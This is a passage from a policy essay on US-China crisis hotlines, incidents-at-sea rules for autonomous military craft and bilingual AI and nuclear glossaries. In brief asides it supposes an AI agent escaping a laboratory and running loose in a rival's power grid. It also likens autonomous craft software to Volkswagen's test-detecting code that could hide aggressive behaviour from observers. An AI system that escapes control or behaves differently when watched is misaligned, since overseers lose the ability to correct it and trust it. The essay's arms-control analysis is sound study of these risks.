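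Most of these accounts come from American officials, who have an interest in portraying China as the side that will not talk. Calls that went well may also have stayed secret, since Milley's became public only because reporters later wrote about it. But China's defence ministry openly defended the 2023 refusal, so at least that one was deliberate.

### The military lines in 2026

Military contacts resumed after the presidents met in November 2023, but they remained easy to interrupt. The two defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). That November the Chinese minister declined a meeting, the first such break in a year (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). A year later Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up new channels between their militaries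 and said that relations had "never been better" (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*).

Officials on both sides have been more positive in 2026. In July Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, said military communication was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). He was speaking at a Chinese embassy party for the anniversary of the Chinese army, where China's ambassador listed four red lines for Washington, beginning with Taiwan.

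When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), reports that the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), places more emphasis on carrying out what the presidents had agreed.

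The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November. Tserkovny's *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profil, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks, although Americans often blame such delays on Beijing. In the meantime, the two militaries have a telephone link governed by the 2015 rules and considerable recent goodwill, which no confrontation on the scale of the one over Pelosi's visit has yet tested.

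### Two generals on a weekly line

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and both have nuclear weapons, yet their armies have kept a telephone line open since 1971. It connects the two directors general of military operations, who run each army's day-to-day campaigns. Since the early 1990s their offices have normally held weekly calls, mostly about firing and crossings along the line that divides Kashmir. In 2004 the governments agreed to upgrade the hotline and add another between their foreign ministries.

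In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck targets across the border. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, later said that he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart straight after the strikes to explain them, but had been brusquely refused. Over the next three days the two countries exchanged missile and artillery fire and, for the first time, used drones against each other on a large scale. India claimed that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in a single night, and Pakistan claimed to have brought down dozens of Indian ones.

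The Pakistani director called at 3.35 pm Indian time on 10 May. He and Ghai agreed that all firing would stop at 5 pm. People in several cities reported drones and explosions that evening, and each government accused the other of breaking the agreement, but the ceasefire soon held. The directors spoke again two days later.

Donald Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, and American officials had been telephoning both capitals, but India insists that the two armies settled it directly. The generals probably did not decide to stop on their own, but they could set the hour and order their troops to stop in less time than the American and Chinese ministries allow themselves to answer a request for a call. The hotline was less useful on 7 May, when Pakistan had just been attacked and wanted to respond before it talked.

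On 9 March 2022, India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It flew more than 100 kilometres past the border before it crashed, without killing anyone. India had a working line to Pakistan's army but did not promptly explain what had happened. Pakistan announced the missile's arrival the next day, and India acknowledged on 11 March that a "technical malfunction" had caused the launch. Pakistan reasonably asked why nobody had called. Better equipment would not have helped, because India failed to call, whereas in the American accounts of incidents with China, the side that wanted to explain called and got no answer.

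### The Chinese objection

Many Chinese officials and scholars think that hotlines make crises more likely. They argue that American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and that Washington would be more willing to risk a collision if it had a reliable way to calm things down afterwards. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders". Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, describes the same worry in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, saying that such steps would normalise behaviour Beijing considers provocative. A Chinese defence spokesman, Tan Kefei, objected to American talk of a hotline at a time when the United States was building up its forces in the region, in remarks quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

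China objects partly because agreeing to a procedure for handling American patrols near its coast may seem to accept that the patrols are legitimate and will continue. Beijing would rather discuss what it considers the underlying problems, including Taiwan and Washington's attitude to China's political system. Hu Bo of Peking University points out that the Soviet Union was roughly the military equal of the United States, while China is not, and a weaker state may prefer to leave a stronger rival unsure how it will react. However, the Carnegie Endowment found some Chinese experts who see real value in military exchanges.

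American officials reply that their forces operate lawfully in international waters and airspace and will continue to with or without a hotline. They also say that Chinese pilots cause much of the danger. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the decade before. Austin told a conference in Singapore that year that dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity.

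The months after Pelosi's visit were a rough test of the Chinese argument that crisis channels encourage the United States to take more risks. Beijing had cut off most military talks, but American patrols and surveillance flights continued. That does not settle whether a dependable hotline would encourage more of them, because the two countries have never had one.

The objection would apply to military AI, since a navy that could explain away a drone's malfunction within minutes might send less reliable drones closer to a rival's shore. The objection is much weaker for a channel that handles civilian accidents. An AI agent escaping from a laboratory in California is not a military patrol, and warning China about it would not require Beijing to concede anything about the South China Sea.

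### What the answered lines had in common

Routine use can ensure that someone is there to answer a hotline, but that person also needs permission to speak. Daily tests kept the Moscow link ready, and weekly calls meant that Indian and Pakistani officers knew how to reach each other in May 2025. The Defense Telephone Link was also used routinely, but David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, recalled that the Chinese picked up test calls and were reluctant to use the line for anything substantive, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Nepali news site Setopati. North and South Korea have dozens of telephone lines between them, including five for daily communication, yet the North stopped answering from February 2016 until January 2018.

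Few people in Beijing have the authority to respond to a hotline call. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up, and in which a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The 2015 rules allow a substitute to take a call, but a substitute without instructions can only listen. The risk reduction centres avoid much of this problem because their staff pass on messages in forms their governments have already approved. Freeman and McFarland support a text line partly because a junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without having to answer it.

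Silence can also be deliberate. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of closing and reopening channels to show displeasure or pleasure with the United States, according to The Standard. Some Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to demonstrate resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring phone call would waste that chance. Using silence as a signal was riskier for Moscow and Washington during the Cold War, because each feared a surprise nuclear attack and sudden silence might have looked like preparation for one.

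Fear also helps explain why China took Milley's call in 2020 and refused Austin's in 2023. In 2020 Beijing was worried about an American attack and badly wanted the information Milley could give. When Austin called, the balloon had already been shot down, and Wei had little to gain from discussing it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that a hotline for AI could go unused in the same way if the incident were politically sensitive. Chinese officials would have strong reasons to answer a call about an American AI agent loose in China's power grid, but far fewer if the agent were Chinese and the grid American, unless they feared what Washington might do while it waited.

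## Incidents-at-sea agreements and proposals for autonomous systems

A hotline lets governments explain a collision after it happens. Navies also try to prevent collisions by agreeing on rules of conduct, and most proposals for military AI borrow from rules that the American and Soviet navies wrote during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and captains on both sides tried to make the other give way. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the destroyer USS Walker on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

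### Rules for two hostile navies

Naval staffs negotiated the US-Soviet agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical talks that drew little political attention. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there.

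The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents on and over the High Seas, known as INCSEA, regulates what happens when the two fleets meet, but does not limit their size or weapons. Under its provisions, as summarised by FAS, captains must take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy sea traffic. A ship spying on another must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges, which at night can blind the people steering. Pilots must approach with caution, and may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop anything hazardous nearby.

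The agreement also has ships use international signals to tell each other what they are doing, since their crews often have no common language. The two navies added codes of their own. The signal IR1 means that a ship is doing oceanographic work, and IR2 means that it is towing survey equipment. Each side tells the other's vessels when submarines are exercising near them, and normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

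After an incident, the two navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Delegations meet once a year to review what has happened. The first of these meetings led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

During the negotiations, the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the US Navy insisted on general standards of conduct and prevailed. Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017. Moss is sympathetic because radar and satellite positioning now make distances easy to measure, and cameras make breaches easy to document. A general duty of caution leaves more room for a captain's judgement but is much harder to write into software than a fixed distance.

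Britain and Russia reached a partial compromise when they revised their own 1986 agreement. The *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021), which the British foreign ministry (FCDO) published before it came into force, requires ships to make radio contact when they come within two nautical miles of each other by day, or three at night. The captains still decide how close to come.

### Fewer collisions, with exceptions

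Incidents seem to have become rarer. In 1985 John Lehman, then the US Navy secretary, said that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". But his own service helped to run the agreement, and a general remark is weaker evidence than a yearly count would be. The end of the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, may also have helped. Friendlier politics can hardly explain the improvement, because relations were much worse in 1985 than at the 1972 summit.

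Thomas Shugart, who studies naval warfare, also concludes that INCSEA made collisions and near-collisions less frequent and less severe. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he counts the Soviet shouldering of American ships in the 1980s as violations. The best-known case fits poorly because INCSEA covers the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The governments were disputing whether warships had a right to pass through those waters, and they settled much of that dispute in a separate text on innocent passage.

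The yearly reviews outlasted the Soviet Union, though with breaks of several years. They did not stop Russian pilots from flying very low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016, or past the USS Porter in the Black Sea the following February. The two navies still met in Rhode Island in 2017 and Moscow in 2018, and they held another review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The reviews at least gave American admirals a scheduled meeting at which to raise complaints about Russian pilots.

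### Washington and Beijing begin with a meeting

China long refused to make a similar agreement with the United States because doing so would have implied that the two were adversaries like the Cold War superpowers, according to a news summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed a weaker agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It set up only a channel for discussing maritime activities, according to JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute. Officers could discuss a dangerous interception at their next meeting, but they had no agreed list of prohibited actions for pilots. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with the American EP-3.

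In August 2014, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* describes the eight weeks of negotiations that followed, including five week-long meetings. In November, the two countries' defence ministers signed two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and the other on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air.

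The rules of behaviour rely heavily on the international regulations for preventing collisions. They also draw on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of safety procedures and signals that nearly two dozen Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, had adopted that April. A supplement on encounters between aircraft followed in September 2015. Under it, pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that rude gestures had contributed to any recent encounter.

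The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the rules a step forward but predicted that some incidents would continue, because the two countries still disagreed about what American forces may do near China's coast. Incidents did continue. Chinese warships nearly collided with American ones in the South China Sea in 2018 and in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023, and the Pentagon's two-year count of risky intercepts dates from the same period.

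For most of those two years, nobody was reviewing the rules, because the MMCA working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024, when VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reported on its return to Honolulu. It is hard to say whether Beijing's cancellation of the talks after Pelosi's visit made Chinese pilots bolder or whether bad relations caused both. The American and Soviet navies treated their INCSEA review as routine professional work, whereas Beijing cancelled MMCA talks to express displeasure.

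The two militaries have since met regularly. They met in Qingdao in November 2024 and again in April and November 2025, as Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* reported. In 2026 they met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed a year of conduct under the 2014 rules and exchanged ideas for the 2027 meeting, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

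The underlying dispute hasn't changed. After the May meeting, the Chinese navy repeated its opposition to threats to China's security "under the pretext of freedom of navigation" (Reuters, *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says*, 2026). Neither the brief notice of that meeting from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) nor the Chinese account of the Shanghai session mentions crewless craft. The officers may well have discussed them in private, since both navies are buying more.

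### A glider and a Reaper

The older rules were written for crewed ships and aircraft. The *Convention on the High Seas* (1958), which INCSEA required both navies to follow, defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under naval discipline. INCSEA defines an aircraft as a manned military craft. Read literally, it requires pilots to keep a respectful distance from crewed planes but not from drones.

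In December 2016, sailors from a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea as a US survey ship, the USNS Bowditch, was about to collect it. The drone was a glider, a slow, torpedo-shaped craft that was measuring the water's temperature and salinity. The Pentagon called it a sovereign vessel of the United States, which no other state had a right to touch. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep passing ships safe.

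Under the 1958 convention, a ship that a government uses only for non-commercial service has complete immunity from every other state. The convention's drafters were not thinking of uncrewed two-metre gliders, and there is no agreement on when one counts as a ship. Seizing the Bowditch would have meant overpowering its crew and would probably have started a major crisis, while taking its glider required only one small boat.

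In the second, rougher case, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. The Reaper is a large drone that a crew on the ground flies by satellite link. By the American account, the fighters dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it until one struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The United States then released video from the Reaper's camera, which showed a fighter spraying fuel as it closed in, and a bent propeller blade afterwards.

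If a pilot had been in the Reaper, the interception would have violated INCSEA's duty of caution and probably its ban on dropping hazardous objects. Shugart doubts that any agreement would have stopped it, because a state that wants to break a rule can do so. That seems right about these two pilots, who were plainly trying to get rid of the drone. A rule would have mattered more afterwards, by giving Washington an agreed standard on which to base a complaint. Britain and Russia had recognised the gap in coverage of drones by 2021, when their protocol removed "manned" from the definitions in their own agreement.

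The absence of a crew can also help contain a dispute. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate. Shugart describes uncrewed craft as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to show resolve without risking lives. But rival states may disagree about how serious an attack on such a craft is, and a government that regards drones as expendable could shoot down one that its rival regards as sovereign territory.

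The glider followed instructions set in advance and people flew the Reaper, so neither craft made complicated decisions. The cases are therefore good evidence of how roughly states handle uncrewed craft, but not of how they would interpret a manoeuvre that a machine chose itself.

### An incidents agreement for machines

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's revised weapons directive, suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on INCSEA. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also use it to share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and to settle questions between militaries, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress.

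They find a second precedent in prize law, the rules by which European navies captured ships in wartime. An eighteenth-century captain might be out of contact with his government for months, much like a drone that has lost its radio link. Prize law set out which ships he could attack, how to mark his own, and what to do with captured cargo and crews. The rules worked as long as obeying them was bearable, but in the First World War a submarine that surfaced to follow them risked being sunk, and they gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

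Horowitz and Scharre therefore want rules that states would follow out of self-interest. For example, a country could announce, without negotiating, that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If its rivals announced the same, no country's autonomous ships would start a fight. But each side would have to take the other's word for how its software behaves, and a false alarm about incoming fire could start the fight the rule is meant to prevent.

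They add several narrower measures:

- Militaries could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how much the machine decides for itself.
- States could keep autonomous craft out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and areas that two countries both claim.
- A military sending an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could tell the other side what behaviour to expect and answer its questions.

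Of these, advance notice looks the most practical because it resembles what INCSEA already requires for dangerous exercises. The basic weakness of markings is that a navy can falsify them, and it might gain from making a remotely piloted boat look autonomous, or the reverse. According to Shugart, a rival can't readily verify whether a craft is under remote control. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be worse than no signal.

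One proposal includes other countries' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, among the areas that states might put off limits to drones. This raises the dispute over American patrols in China's zone, which has complicated every US-China agreement on incidents at sea. An American promise to keep drones out of that zone would look like a concession in the wider dispute over patrols.

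Some Chinese officers have shown interest in the general approach. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited INCSEA as an example. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, gave CNAS $100,000 to explore the proposal. According to its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a participant at one workshop thought the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone else had spent on it before. Horowitz raised the idea again in 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. No governments have signed such an agreement.

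Shugart would start with the agreements that already exist. The United States and its allies would first announce that they were applying the rules for encounters to their own crewless craft. Washington would then use the MMCA meetings to negotiate small changes with China, and later a fuller set. Under the fuller set, each side would provide radio frequencies for crewed ships to contact the other's drones, avoid blinding those drones' navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off its own. He also wants a way for a craft to show that its operators have lost control of it, like the two red lights that ships unable to steer have shown at night for generations.

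Either side could suspend all of Shugart's measures except the one on nuclear weapons at any time. This makes them easier to accept but, as he concedes, less useful in a crisis. China's attitude to verification is another obstacle. According to Shugart, Beijing tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side and wants trust to come first, whereas American negotiators usually hope that verification will create trust.

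### What the expert dialogues have proposed

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security since 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings offers the group a simple model of a military crisis involving AI. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, an AI-enabled platform acts, and the action harms a state, which responds. If that response also relies on AI, the cycle can begin again. Sisson acknowledges that nobody can calculate how likely such a crisis is. Governments could instead begin with the systems closest to deployment, or with those that could fail in the largest number of foreseeable ways.

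Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, responds with eight measures. The most relevant to encounters at sea is a mutual pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for instance when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane. Kahl would also have each side notify the other of exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share the safety lessons. Another measure would protect the crisis channels themselves. Both governments would promise never to fake each other's messages with AI, and would agree on ways to verify a voice or a text. (Kahl's proposals for common definitions belong with the dialogue's wider work on terms.)

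Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, proposes that militaries keep detailed logs of cases in which a system's decision departed sharply from what its operators expected, such as a drone picking the wrong target. Over time, the logs could help distinguish faults in the model from unexpected conditions around it. Sun also proposes advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. He is sceptical of claims that a human is in control, because in many systems the person merely approves the machine's recommendation. His concern applies fairly to Kahl's pledge, because an American captain watching a Chinese drone cannot see how carefully anyone is supervising it.

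Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, gives priority to political questions. She wants the two governments to agree which sensitive areas are closed to cooperation, stop adding to them, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. Kahl's and Sun's proposals are more like each other than like Xiao's, and their two forms of advance notice are similar enough to combine in one draft.

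Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also worked with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva, to hold four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. One of their scenarios resembles the reported American plan to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. In it, military software that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian vessel, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other about it.

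CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) lists agreed measures that are much less specific than the scenario. It says states should first deal with technical faults such as bias and unreliability and learn more about each other's technical approaches. They should also exchange information, including about technical vulnerabilities, so that they can respond to incidents in time. The summary recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgement. Few governments would object to these measures, partly because they do not yet include instructions for naval officers.

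### Rules for software that changes

A captain who has repeatedly met a rival's destroyer has some idea of how its officers behave. An autonomous boat may look the same at each meeting but behave differently because its owner has installed new software. Horowitz and Scharre give a partly convincing answer, which is that a rule of conduct applies to the boat's outward behaviour. Other navies can see whether it keeps its distance even though they can't read its code. The state that sends the boat is responsible for it whichever software version is running.

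Shugart lists a craft's position, speed, lights, broadcasts and conduct in routine encounters as things that can be checked. He lists its response to being fired on or approached very closely among the things that can't. The instructions for those situations would be seen at work only in an emergency, so years of safe routine conduct reveal little about them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only then. A navy could hide an aggressive setting in the same way, or an update could introduce one by mistake.

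Updates also come faster than the reviews. At the pace Hegseth has set for new models, a fleet could go through several versions between two meetings of the MMCA working group. States could reduce the problem by promising to test every update against the encounter rules before sending a craft back to sea. Kahl suggests exchanging principles and documents about testing, but not the code. Horowitz and Scharre see a drawback to that kind of help, because a rival that learns to test its weapons better will also have better weapons.

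Cheating on the rules would at least be visible. If one side's boats began cutting across bows the week after a software update, the other side's radar tracks and video would show the change, and its officers could bring that evidence to the next meeting without having to prove what was in the software.

### Telling an error from an order

If one state's autonomous boat swerves in front of a rival's destroyer, the crew on the bridge can't tell by watching whether a sensor failed, the software produced a manoeuvre its programmers never foresaw, or an admiral ordered it. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human captains create some of the same doubt. But a captain can apologise by radio and turn away, while an autonomous boat that has lost its communications link can't receive an order to stop.

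B can look for clues about whether the swerve was a fault. A fault is more likely if one boat acts oddly than if six do so together, and less likely if A's other ships move to take advantage. These clues are not proof, because A could order a swerve and call it a glitch, which would be an easy way to harass a rival. B might also have caused the swerve. Shugart notes that a navy may deliberately provoke a drone to learn how it reacts, so A would have reason to doubt B's story.

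Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act. The error logs he proposes might help weeks later, but they would come from the side under suspicion, which could edit them and would not want to reveal how its boat makes decisions.

INCSEA avoids much of this difficulty. A captain who shines a searchlight at a bridge has broken the rule whatever he meant by it, and the two sides can deal with his conduct at the review meeting. The same approach would work for most swerves and near misses by machines, since B could record the breach and demand a correction without first deciding whether A had lied. It would not be enough if the boat had killed sailors, because B's leaders would then have to decide within hours whether they were at war.

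In that situation, as at the port, A's most believable message would be one that B could act on, saying that A has lost control of the boat, that B may disable it, and that A will not treat this as an attack. An admiral who had ordered the manoeuvre would have to sacrifice the boat to keep claiming that it was out of control. Even an honest admiral would hesitate, because B might recover the wreck and study it for much longer than the five days China kept the glider.

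## Shared glossaries, from nuclear terms to AI terms

If a navy reports that it has lost control of a boat, its rival needs to understand "lost control" in the same way. An interpreter can usually find a matching term in the other language, but the two governments may still mean different things by it. American and Chinese scientists began comparing their terms, starting with nuclear ones, long before diplomats took up AI.

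### A thousand nuclear terms

On 20 November 2008, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, released a Chinese-English glossary of nearly 1,000 nuclear security terms, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008). One of their committees compiled it with a Chinese group of arms control scientists. The glossary grew out of 20 years of joint discussions, according to the publisher's summary of the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008). The National Academies say the plan was to define about 100 of the terms and only translate the rest.

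Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) describes how the scientists handled difficult terms. When one definition was not enough, they printed several, such as the four for "nuclear weapon", which include one that NATO uses and one from the Russian government. Other terms needed political background. "Self-defensive nuclear strategy" is China's official description of its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. An American who didn't know that might take the phrase for a platitude, since every nuclear power says its weapons are for defence.

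The term "assassin's mace", or *shashoujian*, caused some of the longest arguments. American analysts use it for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists dismissed it as American jargon and did not want it in the book. They agreed to include it after learning that Jiang Zemin, the former president, had once used the term in a speech. The published entry defines it as a metal weapon thrown at an unsuspecting opponent and as a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment, so the Chinese avoided endorsing an American theory about Chinese strategy.

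Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American committee, called the process "enormously useful", though he was judging his own project. The clearest result the academies claim for the process is a second glossary, which governments wrote.

### What five governments would define

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, known as the P5. In 2011 they set up a working group, coordinated by China, on a common glossary. It was meant to make their nuclear consultations more efficient, according to a P5 statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The academies say that the scientists' glossary led to this one, while a P5 official interviewed for *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) said the idea came from treaty negotiations between Washington and Moscow, though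 both accounts may be right.

The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) defines 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The group met in Beijing each September from 2012 to 2014 and worked by consensus, so any of the five governments could keep a term out. The 2022 edition adds 60 terms, some of them in a chapter on verification that explains, for instance, how an inspector can tell from a seal that someone has opened a container.

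Both editions define terms for physics and equipment well. Nuclear material, for example, is subcritical when each fission causes, on average, less than one further fission. Physicists in France and China could test the same assembly and agree on whether it is subcritical.

The glossary has few entries on strategy. The 2015 edition has only one under "strategic policy", for nuclear parity. The 2022 edition adds three: not aiming missiles at any country in peacetime, declaratory policy, and positive security assurances, which are promises to help a state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack. Neither edition defines deterrence, strategic stability, no first use or negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. China makes that last promise without conditions and the other four states attach some, which may explain why the five could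 agree on an entry for positive assurances but not for negative ones.

When the group did define a sensitive term, it sometimes allowed more than one reading. "Nuclear disarmament" can mean either the process leading towards a world without nuclear weapons or the final state after their elimination, so governments that disagree about the pace can use the same term. The English and French versions also differ slightly. The English entry for "nuclear stockpile stewardship" describes a programme that any country might run to keep its warheads working without test explosions, while the French heading calls it an American programme.

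According to Hoell and Persbo, states without nuclear weapons complained that the first edition borrowed many definitions from older glossaries and neglected disarmament. One critic said the work was "adding insult to injury" at a time when the five were questioning earlier disarmament commitments. An official replied that the five had reaffirmed existing definitions by adopting them. This reply is a fair defence of the borrowing, since Russia and China had not written all of the older glossaries, but it doesn't explain the omissions on disarmament.

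In The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University, worries that the glossary omits several general terms that Americans and Chinese use differently. For Americans, a threat requires both the ability and the intention to do harm. The Chinese think more in terms of "security challenges", which include any potentially dangerous situation, even corruption at home. Li's example is an American warhead designed to penetrate underground bunkers. The United States saw no threat to China in it because it was built with North Korea in mind, but China thought it made nuclear use more likely, whoever the intended target was.

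If Li is right, an American assurance that an AI incident was unintended may count for less in Beijing than Washington expects. But intent probably still matters, since many Chinese people cared a great deal about whether the embassy bombing in Belgrade was deliberate.

The glossary had little effect outside the P5's own meetings. When relations between the five were bad in 2017 and 2018, they held no formal conference, despite their common vocabulary. They started work on the second edition in 2019, and China submitted it on behalf of all five to the treaty's next review conference in a working paper (P5, 2021). That conference ended in August 2022 without an agreed final document, and the five have not concluded a nuclear arms treaty together since the first edition appeared. They discussed their nuclear doctrines in a separate series of meetings, where officials could ask one another what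 a phrase meant. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that those conversations were of immense value, and spoke of them more warmly than of the glossary.

### Two lists side by side

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn against treating AI as a new version of nuclear technology. They argue that the comparison overlooks how differently the two technologies work and affect the world, and encourages people to see a repeat of the Cold War in which only two countries matter. The warning also applies to glossaries. The meaning of "subcritical" depends on how neutrons behave, which is the same in every country, but no physical fact determines when a weapon becomes autonomous or when a person is in control of it.

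The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has dealt with this by having each team write and publish its own list for comparison with the other's, rather than seeking a single text. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, including autonomous weapons, lethality and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared what their governments' agencies had already published and deliberately avoided a "lowest common denominator" definition.

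Brookings (2024) published the American list on 30 August 2024. The American team added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The Chinese team published its general list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), and followed it with a first set of risk terms on 22 March 2025. Its second paper on risk, posted on 20 January 2026, is entirely about loss of control, so the term the American team added that day was almost certainly loss of control too. In February 2026 the teams met in Munich again and discussed how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI, according to a Chinese-language report that Tsinghua CISS (2026) published in March.

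The Chinese working group's 14 members in 2024 included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the army's National University of Defense Technology, so the group had ties to the military even though it was unofficial.

Comparing the lists reveals mismatches that a translator would probably miss. Under "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", the Americans describe groups of robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions. Under the same heading, the Chinese list begins with a national standard that defines an AI cluster as a set of computing units, such as servers, under unified control. If a Chinese official reported a fault in an AI cluster, an American officer with only the American list might think the fault was in a swarm of drones rather than a data centre.

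Some glossary terms have no exact equivalent on the other side. One is "decision point", which the US military defines as a moment and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts instead offered an entry on decision-making, in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior wants, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do. This process starts with a superior's order, whereas the American entry leaves the choice to the commander on the spot. The difference partly illustrates why a Chinese officer who picks up a hotline may not be free to say much.

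Separate lists also let each team define terms that a consensus would have excluded. The American team defined strategic stability, which the P5 glossary avoided, as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. This is broader than the Cold War concept, which was mainly about the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons. The American team could publish its definition without the Chinese team accepting the wording.

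### A munition that can be called back

The American experts took their definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override.

The Chinese entry under the same heading doesn't offer a test of that kind. It quotes a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones to prohibit and "acceptable" ones to regulate. An unacceptable system has five basic features:

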